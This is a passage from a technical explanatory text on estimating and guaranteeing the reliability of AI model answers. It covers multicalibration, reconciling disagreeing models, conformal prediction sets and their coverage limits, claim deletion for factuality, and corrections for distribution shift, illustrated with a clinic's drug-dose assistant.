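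However, Fedorova and colleagues construct a case in which an extra class makes the final confidences worse. The algorithm raises its confidence in some answers to 80%, which merges them with other answers that were already at 80% but were all wrong. The average error of the merged set is within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops without separating the two groups.

### When two accurate models disagree

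Two sets of confidences can both be accurate on every listed class and still differ greatly on individual questions. Roth and Tolbert call this the reference class problem *at scale*. Their solution is a procedure called Reconcile, from Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose two models' predictions differ by more than ε on a substantial share of cases.
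2. Divide those cases into the ones where model A gives the higher probability and the ones where model B does. At least one part contains half of them or more.
3. Within that part, the two models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so the actual rate must be more than ε/2 away from at least one of them.
4. That part is therefore a class on which at least one model is measurably wrong. Correcting the model there lowers its Brier score.

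The procedure repeats these steps until few disagreements remain. Like the multicalibration algorithm, it ends because the Brier scores can't fall forever. But nobody has to think of the classes in advance, because they come from the disagreements.

For example, one model might estimate the assistant's success from the question's topic, giving 65% for dose questions and 91% for everything else. Another might use only the language the user writes in, giving 94% for Portuguese and 90% for other languages. If a gap of more than 5 points counts as disagreement, the two models disagree only on the 40 dose questions. The language-based estimates for those questions average 90%, but the success rate is 65%, so Reconcile lowers them by 25 points, to 69% for dose questions in Portuguese and 65% for other dose questions. The two models now agree to within 5 points everywhere, and the nurse's two estimates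 are 65% and 69% instead of 65% and 94%.

Roth and Tolbert estimate that it takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 samples to get two models with Brier scores of at most 0.1 to agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. These figures leave out constant factors, and the explicit limit in the original theorem is 25,600 rounds. But the number of samples doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much detail they use about each case.

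In practice, Reconcile takes far fewer rounds than its theoretical limit. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on pairs of conventional statistical models that predicted outcomes such as reoffending, income and credit risk. Each pair had similar accuracy but differed by more than 20 points on at least 5% of cases. Reconcile finished within seven rounds every time, while the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800, and it nearly always eliminated the disagreements of more than 20 points. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled a whole set of models one after another, the predictions the models ended up agreeing on depended partly on the arbitrary choice of order. On one dataset, two orders gave final squared errors of 0.155 and 0.146.

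#### What agreement leaves open

The two models give similar estimates for dose questions in Portuguese, 65% and 69%, but both could be far from the true rate because they are based almost entirely on other dose questions. Their agreement also doesn't show whether the rate applies to each question or is only an average over questions that differ. Roth and colleagues note that past weather, recorded only by date, can't show whether every day has a 50% chance of rain or half of all days were always certain to be wet.

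The guarantee may exempt the cases that matter most. An operator who asks for agreement on 95% of questions could end up with two models that disagree on every question about drug doses, if those questions make up only 4% of the log. Reconcile can use a smaller exemption, but it then needs more data.

Roth and colleagues consider this from the point of view of Kasey, a man in the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They concede that they can say nothing about his true probability, but reply that such people are rare enough for an institution to have experts review their cases, or to use whichever prediction favours them. The operator of an assistant could similarly send a dose to a pharmacist whenever two estimates of the assistant's reliability differ widely. This is a sensible use of limited staff time, but it won't catch a dose on which both estimates are wrong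 in the same direction.

### What one score means

Writers on fairness often say that a risk score calibrated within groups "means the same thing" for members of each group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this assumes an answer to the reference class problem. In Hu's example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of some outcome. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But it occurs for only 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. Calibration by race and age doesn't determine which of these figures is Emily's risk.

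Adding sex to the list would correct this error but leave the general problem. Hu points out that for any imperfect predictor, we can define a class containing only the cases it gets wrong. The predictor can't be calibrated in that class, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every class. To know what Emily's score means for her, we would need to know that the list includes the right class for her. If we knew how to find that class, we could use its rate directly and wouldn't need to rely on calibration.

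Roth and Tolbert limit their claim to classes that people can identify with finite data and a feasible amount of computation, so the proof about imperfect predictors doesn't apply to it. "Questions this assistant will get wrong" is not such a class. Like the class of dachshunds that died young, it is defined by the outcome being predicted, so nobody can tell whether a new question belongs to it without knowing the right answer. The limit makes multicalibration achievable, and it is reasonable to hold an operator responsible only for errors that someone could have found.

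But the limit doesn't answer Hu's point about Emily, whose sex is an ordinary fact that anyone could have included. Even a long list will omit some such facts, and Hu argues that multicalibration can make individual predictions more accurate without giving each score a single meaning. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for the individual, so the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what people can justifiably claim from a calibrated score. Hu is right about this, because a multicalibrated 80% is a claim about averages over the listed classes, and someone who knows a relevant fact outside the list has good reason to use a different number.

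An operator should therefore publish the list of question classes for which the assistant's confidence was calibrated, along with the confidence itself. If a nurse asks a dose question in Portuguese that contains a decimal comma, and knows that the assistant tends to misread decimal commas, she can check whether the list includes such questions. If it doesn't, a confidence of 80% may be accurate for dose questions and for Portuguese questions but much too high for hers.

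## What conformal prediction guarantees, and for which questions

A confidence figure describes a single answer. An assistant can instead list several possible answers and state how often such lists contain the right one. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, builds these lists, called *prediction sets*, from the output of any model. The share of sets that contain the right answer is their *coverage*. The operator chooses the coverage in advance, and the method provably achieves it even with a small log and a bad model. But coverage is an average over questions, so it depends on which questions are included.

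### Building a prediction set

The most common version is *split* conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe in steps like these:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's output. The choice must not depend on the graded cases used in the next step.
2. For each of n graded cases, calculate the score of the right answer.
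3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. For a target error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a clinic has 99 graded questions about doses and wants an error rate of 10%. The assistant gives each possible dose a probability, and a dose's score is 1 minus that probability. The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 correct doses' scores, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.96, the clinic keeps every dose with a probability of at least 4%. For a new question, the assistant might give 70% to 5 mg, 18% to 50 mg, 7% to 10 mg, and 3% or less to any other dose. The prediction set is then 5, 10 and 50 mg. On an easier question, where one dose has 98%, the set contains only that dose.

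If the answer is a number on a continuous scale, such as a fall in blood pressure, the score can be the distance between the model's estimate and the true value. The prediction set is then an interval around the estimate.

A bad model makes the sets larger but doesn't lower the coverage. If the assistant often gives the right dose a tiny probability, the threshold will be high and most doses will pass. Very small logs also make the sets larger. With fewer than nine graded cases and a 10% target error rate, the threshold's position is beyond the end of the list, so the method keeps every candidate. It therefore can't rule out any dose in the running example, which has only two graded Portuguese dose questions.

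The choice of score determines how useful the sets are. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) proves that ranking candidates by their true probability given the question produces the smallest sets on average. The clinic's score does this if the assistant's probabilities are accurate. The paper also gives a new proof that any method with guaranteed coverage under every exchangeable process must be a form of conformal prediction.

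### The proof from ranks

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means the graded cases and the new case could come in any order without changing their joint probability. If someone shuffles 100 questions, grades the first 99 and treats the last as the new case, every question is equally likely to be the new case. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

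The proof for the clinic's 99 cases is as follows:

1. The right answer to the new question has a score too, although nobody knows it yet. That makes 100 scores.
2. The 100 scores are exchangeable, because the clinic applies the same fixed rule to exchangeable cases. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
3. The prediction set contains the right answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the old ones, which means that its rank among all 100 is at most 90.
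4. The probability of this is 90/100.

Ties can only raise the coverage. With any other number of cases n, rounding up the position adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the coverage. Without ties, the coverage is therefore between 90% and 91% for any log of at least 99 cases.

The proof uses no facts about doses, language models or the accuracy of the probabilities, but it does require a score chosen without looking at the 99 cases. If the clinic tries two models on these cases and keeps the one with the smaller errors, it has fitted its choice to the old cases but not to the new one. The new score is no longer exchangeable with the others, so coverage may fall below 90%.

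Assuming exchangeability also means choosing a reference class. The clinic has to treat the new question as one more draw from whatever produced the 99 in the log, which is reasonable only before anyone reads it. Once the nurse sees that it concerns a newborn, she knows it differs from most of the logged questions. The 90% guarantee still holds for the clinic's questions as a whole, but it may not hold for questions about newborns.

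### What the 90% averages over

The guarantee averages over both which new question arrives and which graded cases ended up in the log. If many clinics each drew their own 99 cases, set their own threshold and answered one new question, at least 90% of their prediction sets would contain the right answer. A single clinic draws its log once and uses the same threshold for thousands of questions, so its long-run coverage may be above or below 90%.

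If cases are independent and scores are continuous, the coverage of a threshold set from 99 graded cases follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 6% of clinics setting thresholds this way would have coverage below 85%, and 46% would have coverage below 90%. With 999 graded cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 percentage point.

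A clinic that wants more assurance about its own threshold can set it higher. If it uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, the chance that its coverage is below 90% falls from 46% to 2.5%, but its prediction sets will be larger. This calculation requires independent cases, whereas the basic guarantee requires only exchangeability.

The average over logs can hide much larger differences between them in a variant called *full* conformal prediction, which retrains the model for every candidate answer instead of setting aside separate cases for the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with a large log and a 10% target miss rate, about 10% of the logs that could be drawn make the method miss every future answer. Average coverage is still at least 90%, because coverage with the other logs is high enough to offset these failures. The score is deliberately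 contrived and nobody would use it, but it satisfies the theorem's conditions.

The confidence intervals used earlier for success rates narrow towards a single figure as the operator grades more answers. A prediction set contains possible answers to one question. Grading more cases brings its coverage closer to the target, but if the assistant can't tell 5 mg from 50 mg, both doses will stay in the set however long the log becomes. Instead of taking one answer per question and estimating how often such answers are right, the operator chooses the rate first and finds out how many answers it takes to reach it.

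### Marginal and conditional coverage

Coverage averaged over all questions is *marginal*, and coverage for questions of a given kind is *conditional*. Suppose nine tenths of a clinic's questions are about adults and one tenth are about children. If its prediction sets contain the right dose for 95% of the adult questions and 45% of the child questions, the marginal coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

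The sets meet their target exactly, but for a child they miss the right dose more often than they include it. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) give a more extreme example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's forecasts of how far a drug will lower blood pressure could have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients. They add that patients would hardly be comforted to know that their own inaccurate forecast was offset by a very accurate one for someone else.

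If each single answer counts as a prediction set, the assistant in the running example already has 90% marginal coverage without any conformal method, but only 65% coverage on dose questions. A 90% marginal guarantee therefore adds little to the base rate in the first row of the log, although set sizes can help show which questions are hard.

The error rate can even depend on the size of the set. A nurse might give the dose herself when the set contains only one and call a pharmacist when it contains several. Suppose 60 of every 100 sets contain one dose, and 51 of those are right, while 39 of the other 40 sets include the right dose. Overall, 90 of the 100 sets again contain the right dose, but the doses she gives without checking are right only 85% of the time. If the clinic plans to use the sets this way, it needs to measure the error rate on single-dose sets separately.

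### Why no method can cover every individual question

The ideal guarantee would be 90% coverage for each exact question, whatever process produces the questions and answers. A theorem due to Vovk and to Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman shows that only useless prediction sets can achieve this. Angelopoulos and colleagues state it for settings where no exact question has a positive chance of recurring. In those settings, any method with the ideal guarantee must include each candidate answer to each question, however absurd, with a probability of at least 90%.

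If the answers are numbers with no upper limit, the average length of the prediction interval is infinite. If there are 20 possible doses, Tibshirani and colleagues show that the prediction set must contain at least 18 on average. One could do equally well without reading the question, by listing all 20 doses 90% of the time and none otherwise.

A log contains no information about a question that isn't in it, unless we assume that questions resemble each other. Suppose that at one clinic, a particular question has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up each time, and its right answer is 5 mg. A second clinic is identical except that the right answer to this question is 500 mg.

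1. A method that covers every question at every possible clinic must include 500 mg at the second clinic at least 90% of the time.
2. The logs of the two clinics can differ only if the question is among the 99 graded cases, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10,000.
3. The method therefore has almost exactly the same data at both clinics, so it must include 500 mg at the first clinic at least 89.99% of the time.
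4. The same argument works for any other dose.

The 89.99% rises toward the theorem's 90% as the chance of seeing the question again approaches zero. Users can phrase a request in so many ways that most questions an assistant receives are probably at least this rare.

The theorem also rules out a method that keeps the ideal guarantee for every possible process while giving small sets when the data are well behaved and large ones only when they aren't. Any method with that guarantee gives useless sets even for the simplest process, because nothing in the log can prove that the process is simple.

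Assumptions about the data avoid the problem. As Tibshirani and colleagues point out, the standard prediction interval from linear regression covers the truth at the stated rate for each individual case, provided that the outcome follows a straight line with normally distributed errors of constant size. Under that assumption, every case in the log is evidence about every other. Most people would accept a weaker assumption, such as that the assistant is about as reliable on a question as on close paraphrases of it. But someone has to decide which questions are close enough, which is the original reference class problem.

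### Coverage for every large class

An overseer might settle for coverage in every class above a certain size. Barber and colleagues consider requiring 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet this requirement is to aim for 99.5% marginal coverage. The method then misses the answer for at most 5 patients in 1,000. Even if all five were in one group of 100, that group would have 95% coverage.

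They prove that essentially no method does better. For outcomes on a continuous scale, any method that meets the requirement for every possible process must produce intervals about as long, on average, as the best ones with 99.5% marginal coverage. If errors follow a normal distribution, the 99.5% intervals are 43% longer than 95% intervals. The difference is larger when extreme errors are more common.

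Coverage quickly becomes harder to guarantee as classes get smaller. Dose questions make up 4% of the assistant's log. To guarantee 90% coverage in every class of that size, an operator would have to aim for 99.6% overall. The operator would then need at least 249 graded cases before the method could exclude any answer, and with only that many, the threshold would depend on the worst case in the log.

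The requirement is so hard to meet because "every class" includes classes defined by the outcome, like the dachshunds that died young. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that, in this setting, covering every class of questions above a given size implies covering every set of question-and-answer pairs above that size, including a set made up only of pairs that the method gets wrong.

### Guarantees for chosen classes

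Coverage is much easier to guarantee for a fixed list of classes. If the classes don't overlap, the operator can set a separate threshold for each one, using only that class's graded cases. This is called *Mondrian* conformal prediction. Each new question gets its class's threshold, and the proof from ranks applies within the class.

The next table gives the position of the threshold for a 10% error rate when the operator uses only one of the running example's classes. The last column gives the standard deviation of coverage across logs, assuming independent cases with continuous scores.

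| Class used | Graded cases | Position of the threshold | Variation in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 901st | 0.9 points |
| Medical questions | 100 | 91st | 3.0 points |
| Questions in Portuguese | 50 | 46th | 4.1 points |
| Questions asking for a drug dose | 40 | 37th | 4.6 points |
| Drug-dose questions in Portuguese | 2 | None, so keep every answer | None |

In each of the first four rows, average coverage for the class is at least 90%, which means longer lists for dose questions. Small classes give less stable results, as they do for success rates. But a success rate of "2 out of 2" looks reassuring despite the lack of data, whereas a conformal method returns more candidates when data is scarce.

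Classes can also depend on the right answer. Of the drug pairs the assistant checks, 10 in 1,000 are dangerous, so a method that always returned "safe" would have 99% marginal coverage and miss every dangerous pair. *Label-conditional* conformal prediction prevents this by setting one threshold from the graded dangerous pairs and another from the graded safe ones. At least 90% of dangerous pairs then get a set that includes "dangerous". The operator needs at least nine graded dangerous pairs, because with fewer, every set will include "dangerous" whether or not the pair is.

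#### Overlapping classes

A dose question in Portuguese belongs to two classes with different thresholds. Barber and colleagues use the highest threshold of any class that contains the question, ignoring classes with too few graded cases. Coverage then meets the target in every sufficiently large class on the list, but the sets are often larger than necessary because one difficult class determines the threshold for every question in it.

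In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) developed a method that is less wasteful. It calculates the threshold as a sum, with one adjustment for each class that a question belongs to, so a dose question in Portuguese gets both the dose adjustment and the Portuguese one. The method chooses the adjustments by *quantile regression*, a way of fitting a chosen percentile of the scores instead of their average, and treats the new question as part of the data. If there are K classes, the coverage within class G is at least 1 − α and at most

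1 − α + K / [(n + 1) × P(G)],

where P(G) is the share of questions in the class. With 1,000 graded cases and a list made up of the first four classes in the table, coverage is between 90% and 94% for medical questions, but could be anywhere from 90% to 100% for dose questions. The upper limit is useful because coverage far above the target usually means needlessly long lists. A version that adds some randomness gives exactly 90% in every class.

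The idea is close to multiaccuracy, with coverage in place of average confidence. Coverage at every individual question is equivalent to correct coverage under every weighting of the questions. Gibbs and colleagues require correct coverage only under a chosen family of weightings. A family with only equal weights gives ordinary marginal coverage, and one that contains the listed classes gives coverage in each of them. For very rich families, they can't guarantee the target coverage, but they can estimate how far the actual coverage is from it. As with multicalibration, unlisted classes get no guarantee.

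#### Neighbourhoods of similar questions

Instead of listing classes, an overseer may ask for coverage among questions similar to the target. One way to define similarity is to use a language model to turn each question into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treat questions within a certain distance of the target as similar. Each choice of centre and distance defines another class.

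Barber and colleagues show that this family can be too rich. They measure richness by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a family of classes can divide in every possible way. For neighbourhoods in a space of d dimensions, it is d + 1. If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of graded cases, guaranteeing coverage in every neighbourhood above a minimum size, for every exchangeable process, is as hard as guaranteeing it in every class of that size. This applies to an operator with 500 graded cases and embeddings of 1,024 numbers. The guarantee can become feasible with far more cases than dimensions, or with a few meaningful features in place of the full embedding.

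Another approach is to limit how much coverage varies between neighbourhoods. In *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, Lee and Ren (2025) choose neighbourhoods at random and consider the miss rate in each, which is the share of prediction sets that omit the right answer. Ordinary conformal prediction limits the average miss rate to α. Lee and Ren limit the average *squared* miss rate to α², which penalises a few very bad neighbourhoods more than many slightly bad ones. To estimate the squared rate, they assign two graded cases to each neighbourhood, because the chance of missing both is the square of the chance of missing one.

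The clinic's miss rates are 5% for adults and 55% for children, which average 10%. If each neighbourhood contains only adults or only children, the average squared miss rate is 0.0325, more than three times the limit of 0.01. If the miss rate for adults stays at 5%, the rate for children can be at most 28%. With a 10% target, the miss rate can reach 20% in at most a quarter of neighbourhoods, compared with half under a marginal guarantee. Using cubes instead of squares lowers that maximum from a quarter to an eighth, but higher powers need much more data, and Lee and Ren recommend squares for most purposes.

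They tested the method on simulated data with a noisy region, where outcomes varied five times as much as elsewhere. With a score that ignored the difference in noise, ordinary conformal prediction met its overall target but missed much more often in some cases, probably those in the noisy region. The new method lowered these miss rates by widening its intervals. With a score that adapted to the noise, the two methods gave similar intervals. So a good score can provide much of the conditional coverage that a marginal guarantee doesn't ensure, but the operator may not know whether the score is good enough.

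All of this concerns average coverage within a neighbourhood. A single question can still be much harder than those around it, like the one variant that most models failed in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### Removing doubtful claims from text

A list of candidate answers works for doses or multiple-choice questions, but nobody can list every possible biography or medical explanation. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies conformal prediction to free text by making the text less specific. The paper treats a statement as a prediction set containing all the more detailed statements that imply it. For example, the set for "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes every statement that he was born in a particular town or on a particular farm in the state. Removing details from a text enlarges the set, and the set contains the truth exactly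 when the statement is correct.

In practice, they used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to split each output into separate claims and estimate how confident it was in each. The method then works much as before:

1. For each graded text, find the lowest confidence threshold at which deleting every claim at or below it leaves no false claims, and at which any stricter threshold is also safe.
2. Sort these thresholds and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
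3. In a new text, delete every claim with confidence at or below that threshold.

Suppose a graded biography contains four claims with confidences of 95%, 90%, 70% and 60%, and only the 70% claim is false. Its safe threshold is 70%, because deleting every claim at or below that level removes the false one, though it also removes the true claim at 60%. If the 90th smallest threshold among 99 graded biographies is 85%, the operator deletes every claim at or below 85% from new biographies. At least 90% of the shortened biographies will contain no false claims, on average over new biographies and sets of graded ones.

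This standard is demanding because a single false claim makes the whole text count as wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct outputs from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a test that uses biographies. The share rose from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. In each case, the outputs kept most of their claims.

An empty text counts as correct because it contains no false claims, so an operator can reach any target by deleting enough claims. The share of correct texts is therefore informative only when reported with the share of claims kept. The guarantee also covers only correctness as the grader judges it. If the people or software checking the 99 biographies accept a false date, the method will learn to keep similar claims.

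The guarantee is marginal too, so it could hold across all biographies while failing for obscure people, about whom a model may have read little. In Liu and Wu's biographies, calibration was much worse for some groups of people than overall, so the concern is realistic. Later in 2024, John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès addressed it by extending their method for chosen classes to the deletion of claims, which they tested on biographies and medical questions. They also trained the confidence scores to delete fewer true claims.

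They also let the promised level vary from one text to another. Under a fixed 90% target, a text on a difficult subject may lose nearly all of its content. If the level can vary, the operator can keep more of the text and attach a weaker promise, such as 70%. The reader then gets a more useful text, and the operator has again chosen the reference class for its reliability report.

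## When new questions or the system itself differ from the record

An operator can choose a reference class carefully and still find that it has changed. Suppose the clinic's coverage figures, 95% for adult questions and 45% for child questions, were success rates instead. With nine adult questions for every child question, they again average 90%. The clinic then opens a children's ward, and half of the new questions are about children. The success rate becomes

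0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%.

The assistant is as good as before on each kind of question, and 90% is still the correct figure for the log. But the new questions come from a different reference class, and nobody announced the change. Statisticians call this *distribution shift*, a difference between the process that produced the graded cases and the one that produces the new cases. It breaks exchangeability, so guarantees that held for the old questions may fail for the new ones.

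### Kinds of shift

The children's ward brings a new mix of questions, but each question still has the same right answer. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. How often each answer is the right one can also change, which is called *label shift*. When 10 in 1,000 drug pairs were dangerous, about 8% of the drug checker's flags were correct. If 100 in 1,000 are dangerous, the same checker flags 90 dangerous pairs and 90 safe ones, so half its flags are correct.

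Shift can also change which answer to a question is right. If a new edition of the dosing handbook revises a fifth of the doses and the assistant keeps giving the old ones, its success rate falls from 90% to about 72%, even though users ask the same questions.

The system itself may change, through an update or a different setting, while the questions and right answers stay the same.

Finally, users may bring harder questions because the system did well. Nurses who see a 90% success rate on mostly routine questions may start sending the assistant the cases they used to take to a pharmacist. Publishing the rate then helps make it false, much as Venn expected his insurance tables to attract the wrong customers.

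An operator can detect a change in the mix of questions by comparing new questions with old ones, without grading any answers. A revised handbook doesn't change the questions, so somebody has to grade new answers or notice the revision. A correct alarm may still not show how much reliability will fall. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) covers eight prediction tasks on one company-supply dataset. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, set the conformal thresholds on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested the models on data from after July. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and 77.1 on another. Standard shift detectors raised an alarm for all eight tasks, but the strength of the alarm barely correlated with the loss of coverage.

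A model's reliance on its single most important input was a better warning sign, and had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. This is weak evidence because there were only eight tasks, and the correlation was much lower for neural networks. One model that relied heavily on a single input lost almost no coverage.

### Weighting past cases to match the new mix

If only the mix has changed, the operator can correct for it by giving each graded case the weight

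w(x) = share of new questions like x / share of old questions like x.

For the clinic, each adult question gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each child question gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Suppose the log contains 900 adult questions, 855 answered correctly, and 100 child questions, 45 answered correctly. The weighted number of correct answers is 855 × 0.56 + 45 × 5 ≈ 700 out of a weighted total of 1,000, so the operator gets a new success rate of 70% without grading any new answers.

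Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied this idea to prediction sets. Ordinary conformal prediction counts each graded score equally when it sets the threshold. The weighted version gives case i the share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)],

where x is the new question. The new question's own share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinitely high score, because nobody knows its true score yet. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares add up to at least 90%. Marginal coverage on the new mix is then at least 90%.

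"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tested prediction intervals that weight old cases to match the mix of new ones. The data were 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, and the shift was created by sampling some test cases more often than others. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered an average of 82.2% of the shifted cases. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The estimates came from a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones without using the outcomes. If the classifier gives a case probability p of being new, the case's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p).

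Weighting makes the log less informative, because a few cases count for a lot. A common formula for the *effective sample size* is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size for the clinic's 1,000 cases is 360. In a log of 20 cases, 18 about adults and two about children, a new question about a child would get 20% of the total weight. That exceeds the 10% error allowance, so the method would have to keep every possible answer.

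Some guarantees depend on the largest weight instead, which can make them much more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) discusses an example in which one rare group has a weight of about 21 and everything else about 0.99. Any bound scaled by the largest weight in effect divides the log's size by about 21, although the formula above reduces it by only about a sixth.

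The method assumes that the relation between questions and right answers is unchanged, so it can't correct for a revised handbook. It also assumes that every kind of new question appears in the old process. If the clinic had never received a question about a child, the weight for children would be infinite. The operator must also know the weights or estimate them well, which can be easy when a single feature accounts for the change. Tibshirani and colleagues imagine a hospital that shares only the proportion of its patients with some sensitive characteristic. That is enough to calculate the weights if patients with that characteristic are otherwise alike at both hospitals. The clinic could use the share of questions about children in the same way, but only if the new ward's questions about children resemble the old ones. "Questions about children" would be the wrong class to weight by if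 the ward treats newborns and the log covers teenagers.

### Bounding the loss when the shift is unknown

Often the operator suspects that something has changed but can't say what. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a limit on how much coverage a shift can cost, whatever its cause. The operator gives each graded case a fixed weight between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data. Then

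lost coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all the cases would change if past case i and the new case swapped places. It is a *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0, so the weights do not reduce the guaranteed coverage.

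The weights help when conditions change gradually. Suppose the cases are independent and the process that produces them changes by at most 0.01 percentage points with each question. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the formula limits the loss to about 10 points. If the operator multiplies the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time, the limit falls to about 2 points, because the oldest and least relevant cases hardly count. But the effective sample size also falls, to about 200.

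In a test on Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% coverage target for a long stretch, while a weighted version stayed close to it.

The limit can be too loose to use when the shift is sudden. If the share of child questions rises from 10% to 50%, the distance between an old case and a new one is 0.4, and the formula allows coverage to drop by up to 64 percentage points. If the prediction sets cover 95% of adult cases and 45% of child cases, the actual drop is 20 points. A bigger problem is that nobody can calculate the distances without knowing the right answers to the new questions. An operator who relies on the formula therefore has to assume that recent cases resemble the next one. That assumption is a choice of reference class, and coverage can fall if it is wrong.

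### Shifts between subjects in language-model questions

Weighting is hard to apply to text. A question can vary in so many ways that the operator can't reliably estimate how much more common each kind has become. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, address this by comparing embeddings instead of the questions themselves:

1. Turn the old graded questions and a batch of new ungraded ones into embeddings.
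2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and use its probabilities to weight the graded cases.
3. Replace the new question's own weight with the largest weight of any graded case.
4. Set one threshold for the whole new batch.

The third step is needed because even embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the new question's estimated weight can be large enough to make the method keep every answer, which is valid but useless. The replacement makes the number of answers kept depend on the effective sample size. At a 90% target, the method must keep every answer if that size is below nine, and never has to if the size is at least 81.

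They tested the method on 16 open models with multiple-choice questions from 17 MMLU subjects, setting the threshold on one subject and testing it on another for all 272 ordered pairs. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well below its 90% coverage target on some pairs for every model, and missed it on more than half the pairs for several models. The new method raised median coverage for all 16 models, with modestly larger prediction sets. It helped most where the ordinary method had fallen furthest short and changed little where coverage was already adequate, so it wasn't just enlarging every set.

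However, these results don't guarantee 90% coverage for each new subject. Lin and colleagues prove a lower limit on coverage, but it includes a loss term like the one in Barber and colleagues' formula. The loss is small if questions with similar embeddings have similar scores. Two dose questions that differ only in a decimal comma may have almost identical embeddings, yet the assistant may get one right and the other wrong. The choice of reference class therefore depends partly on the embedding model. The method also needs a batch of new questions in advance, which a clinic may have but a user with a single question does not.

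### Adjusting the threshold after each error

If somebody grades each answer soon after the assistant gives it, the operator can correct for shift without knowing its kind or size. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, begin with the target error rate α and update the rate used to set the next threshold:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest prediction set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it. The step size γ determines how quickly the method reacts. With a target miss rate of 10% and the paper's step size of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

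The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If αₜ falls below zero, the method keeps every possible answer, so it can't miss and αₜ must rise. If αₜ goes above one, the set is empty, so the method must miss and αₜ must fall. Since αₜ can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, the misses and successes have to balance. After T questions, the observed error rate differs from the target by at most

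(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

If α₁ is 10%, this is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 1.8 after 10,000. The proof doesn't depend on where the questions come from, so it covers a new ward, a revised handbook, a software update and users who react to past results.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily swings in share prices. Intervals with a fixed error rate failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed near their 90% target. The adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks they examined, though they showed results for only four, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them.

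The guarantee covers only a long-run average. Starting from 10%, the method can miss 23 times in a row before it begins to keep every answer. Listing every dose for the clinic's next few hundred patients can then restore the average, but it can't undo the 23 wrong doses. The average can also stay on target indefinitely while the miss rate is 5% for adults and 55% for children. In Lee's supply-chain tasks, the adaptive method restored average coverage under severe shift, but its sets were much less informative.

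A larger step size shortens a run of misses but makes the sets swing between too large and too small. An earlier result required the operator to know the size of the shift, but the follow-up *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives limits on short-term error without that requirement. These limits hold only if the scores behave fairly smoothly, and the method still depends on answers being graded quickly. If the clinic doesn't learn that a dose was wrong until a patient falls ill, the threshold may adjust too late.

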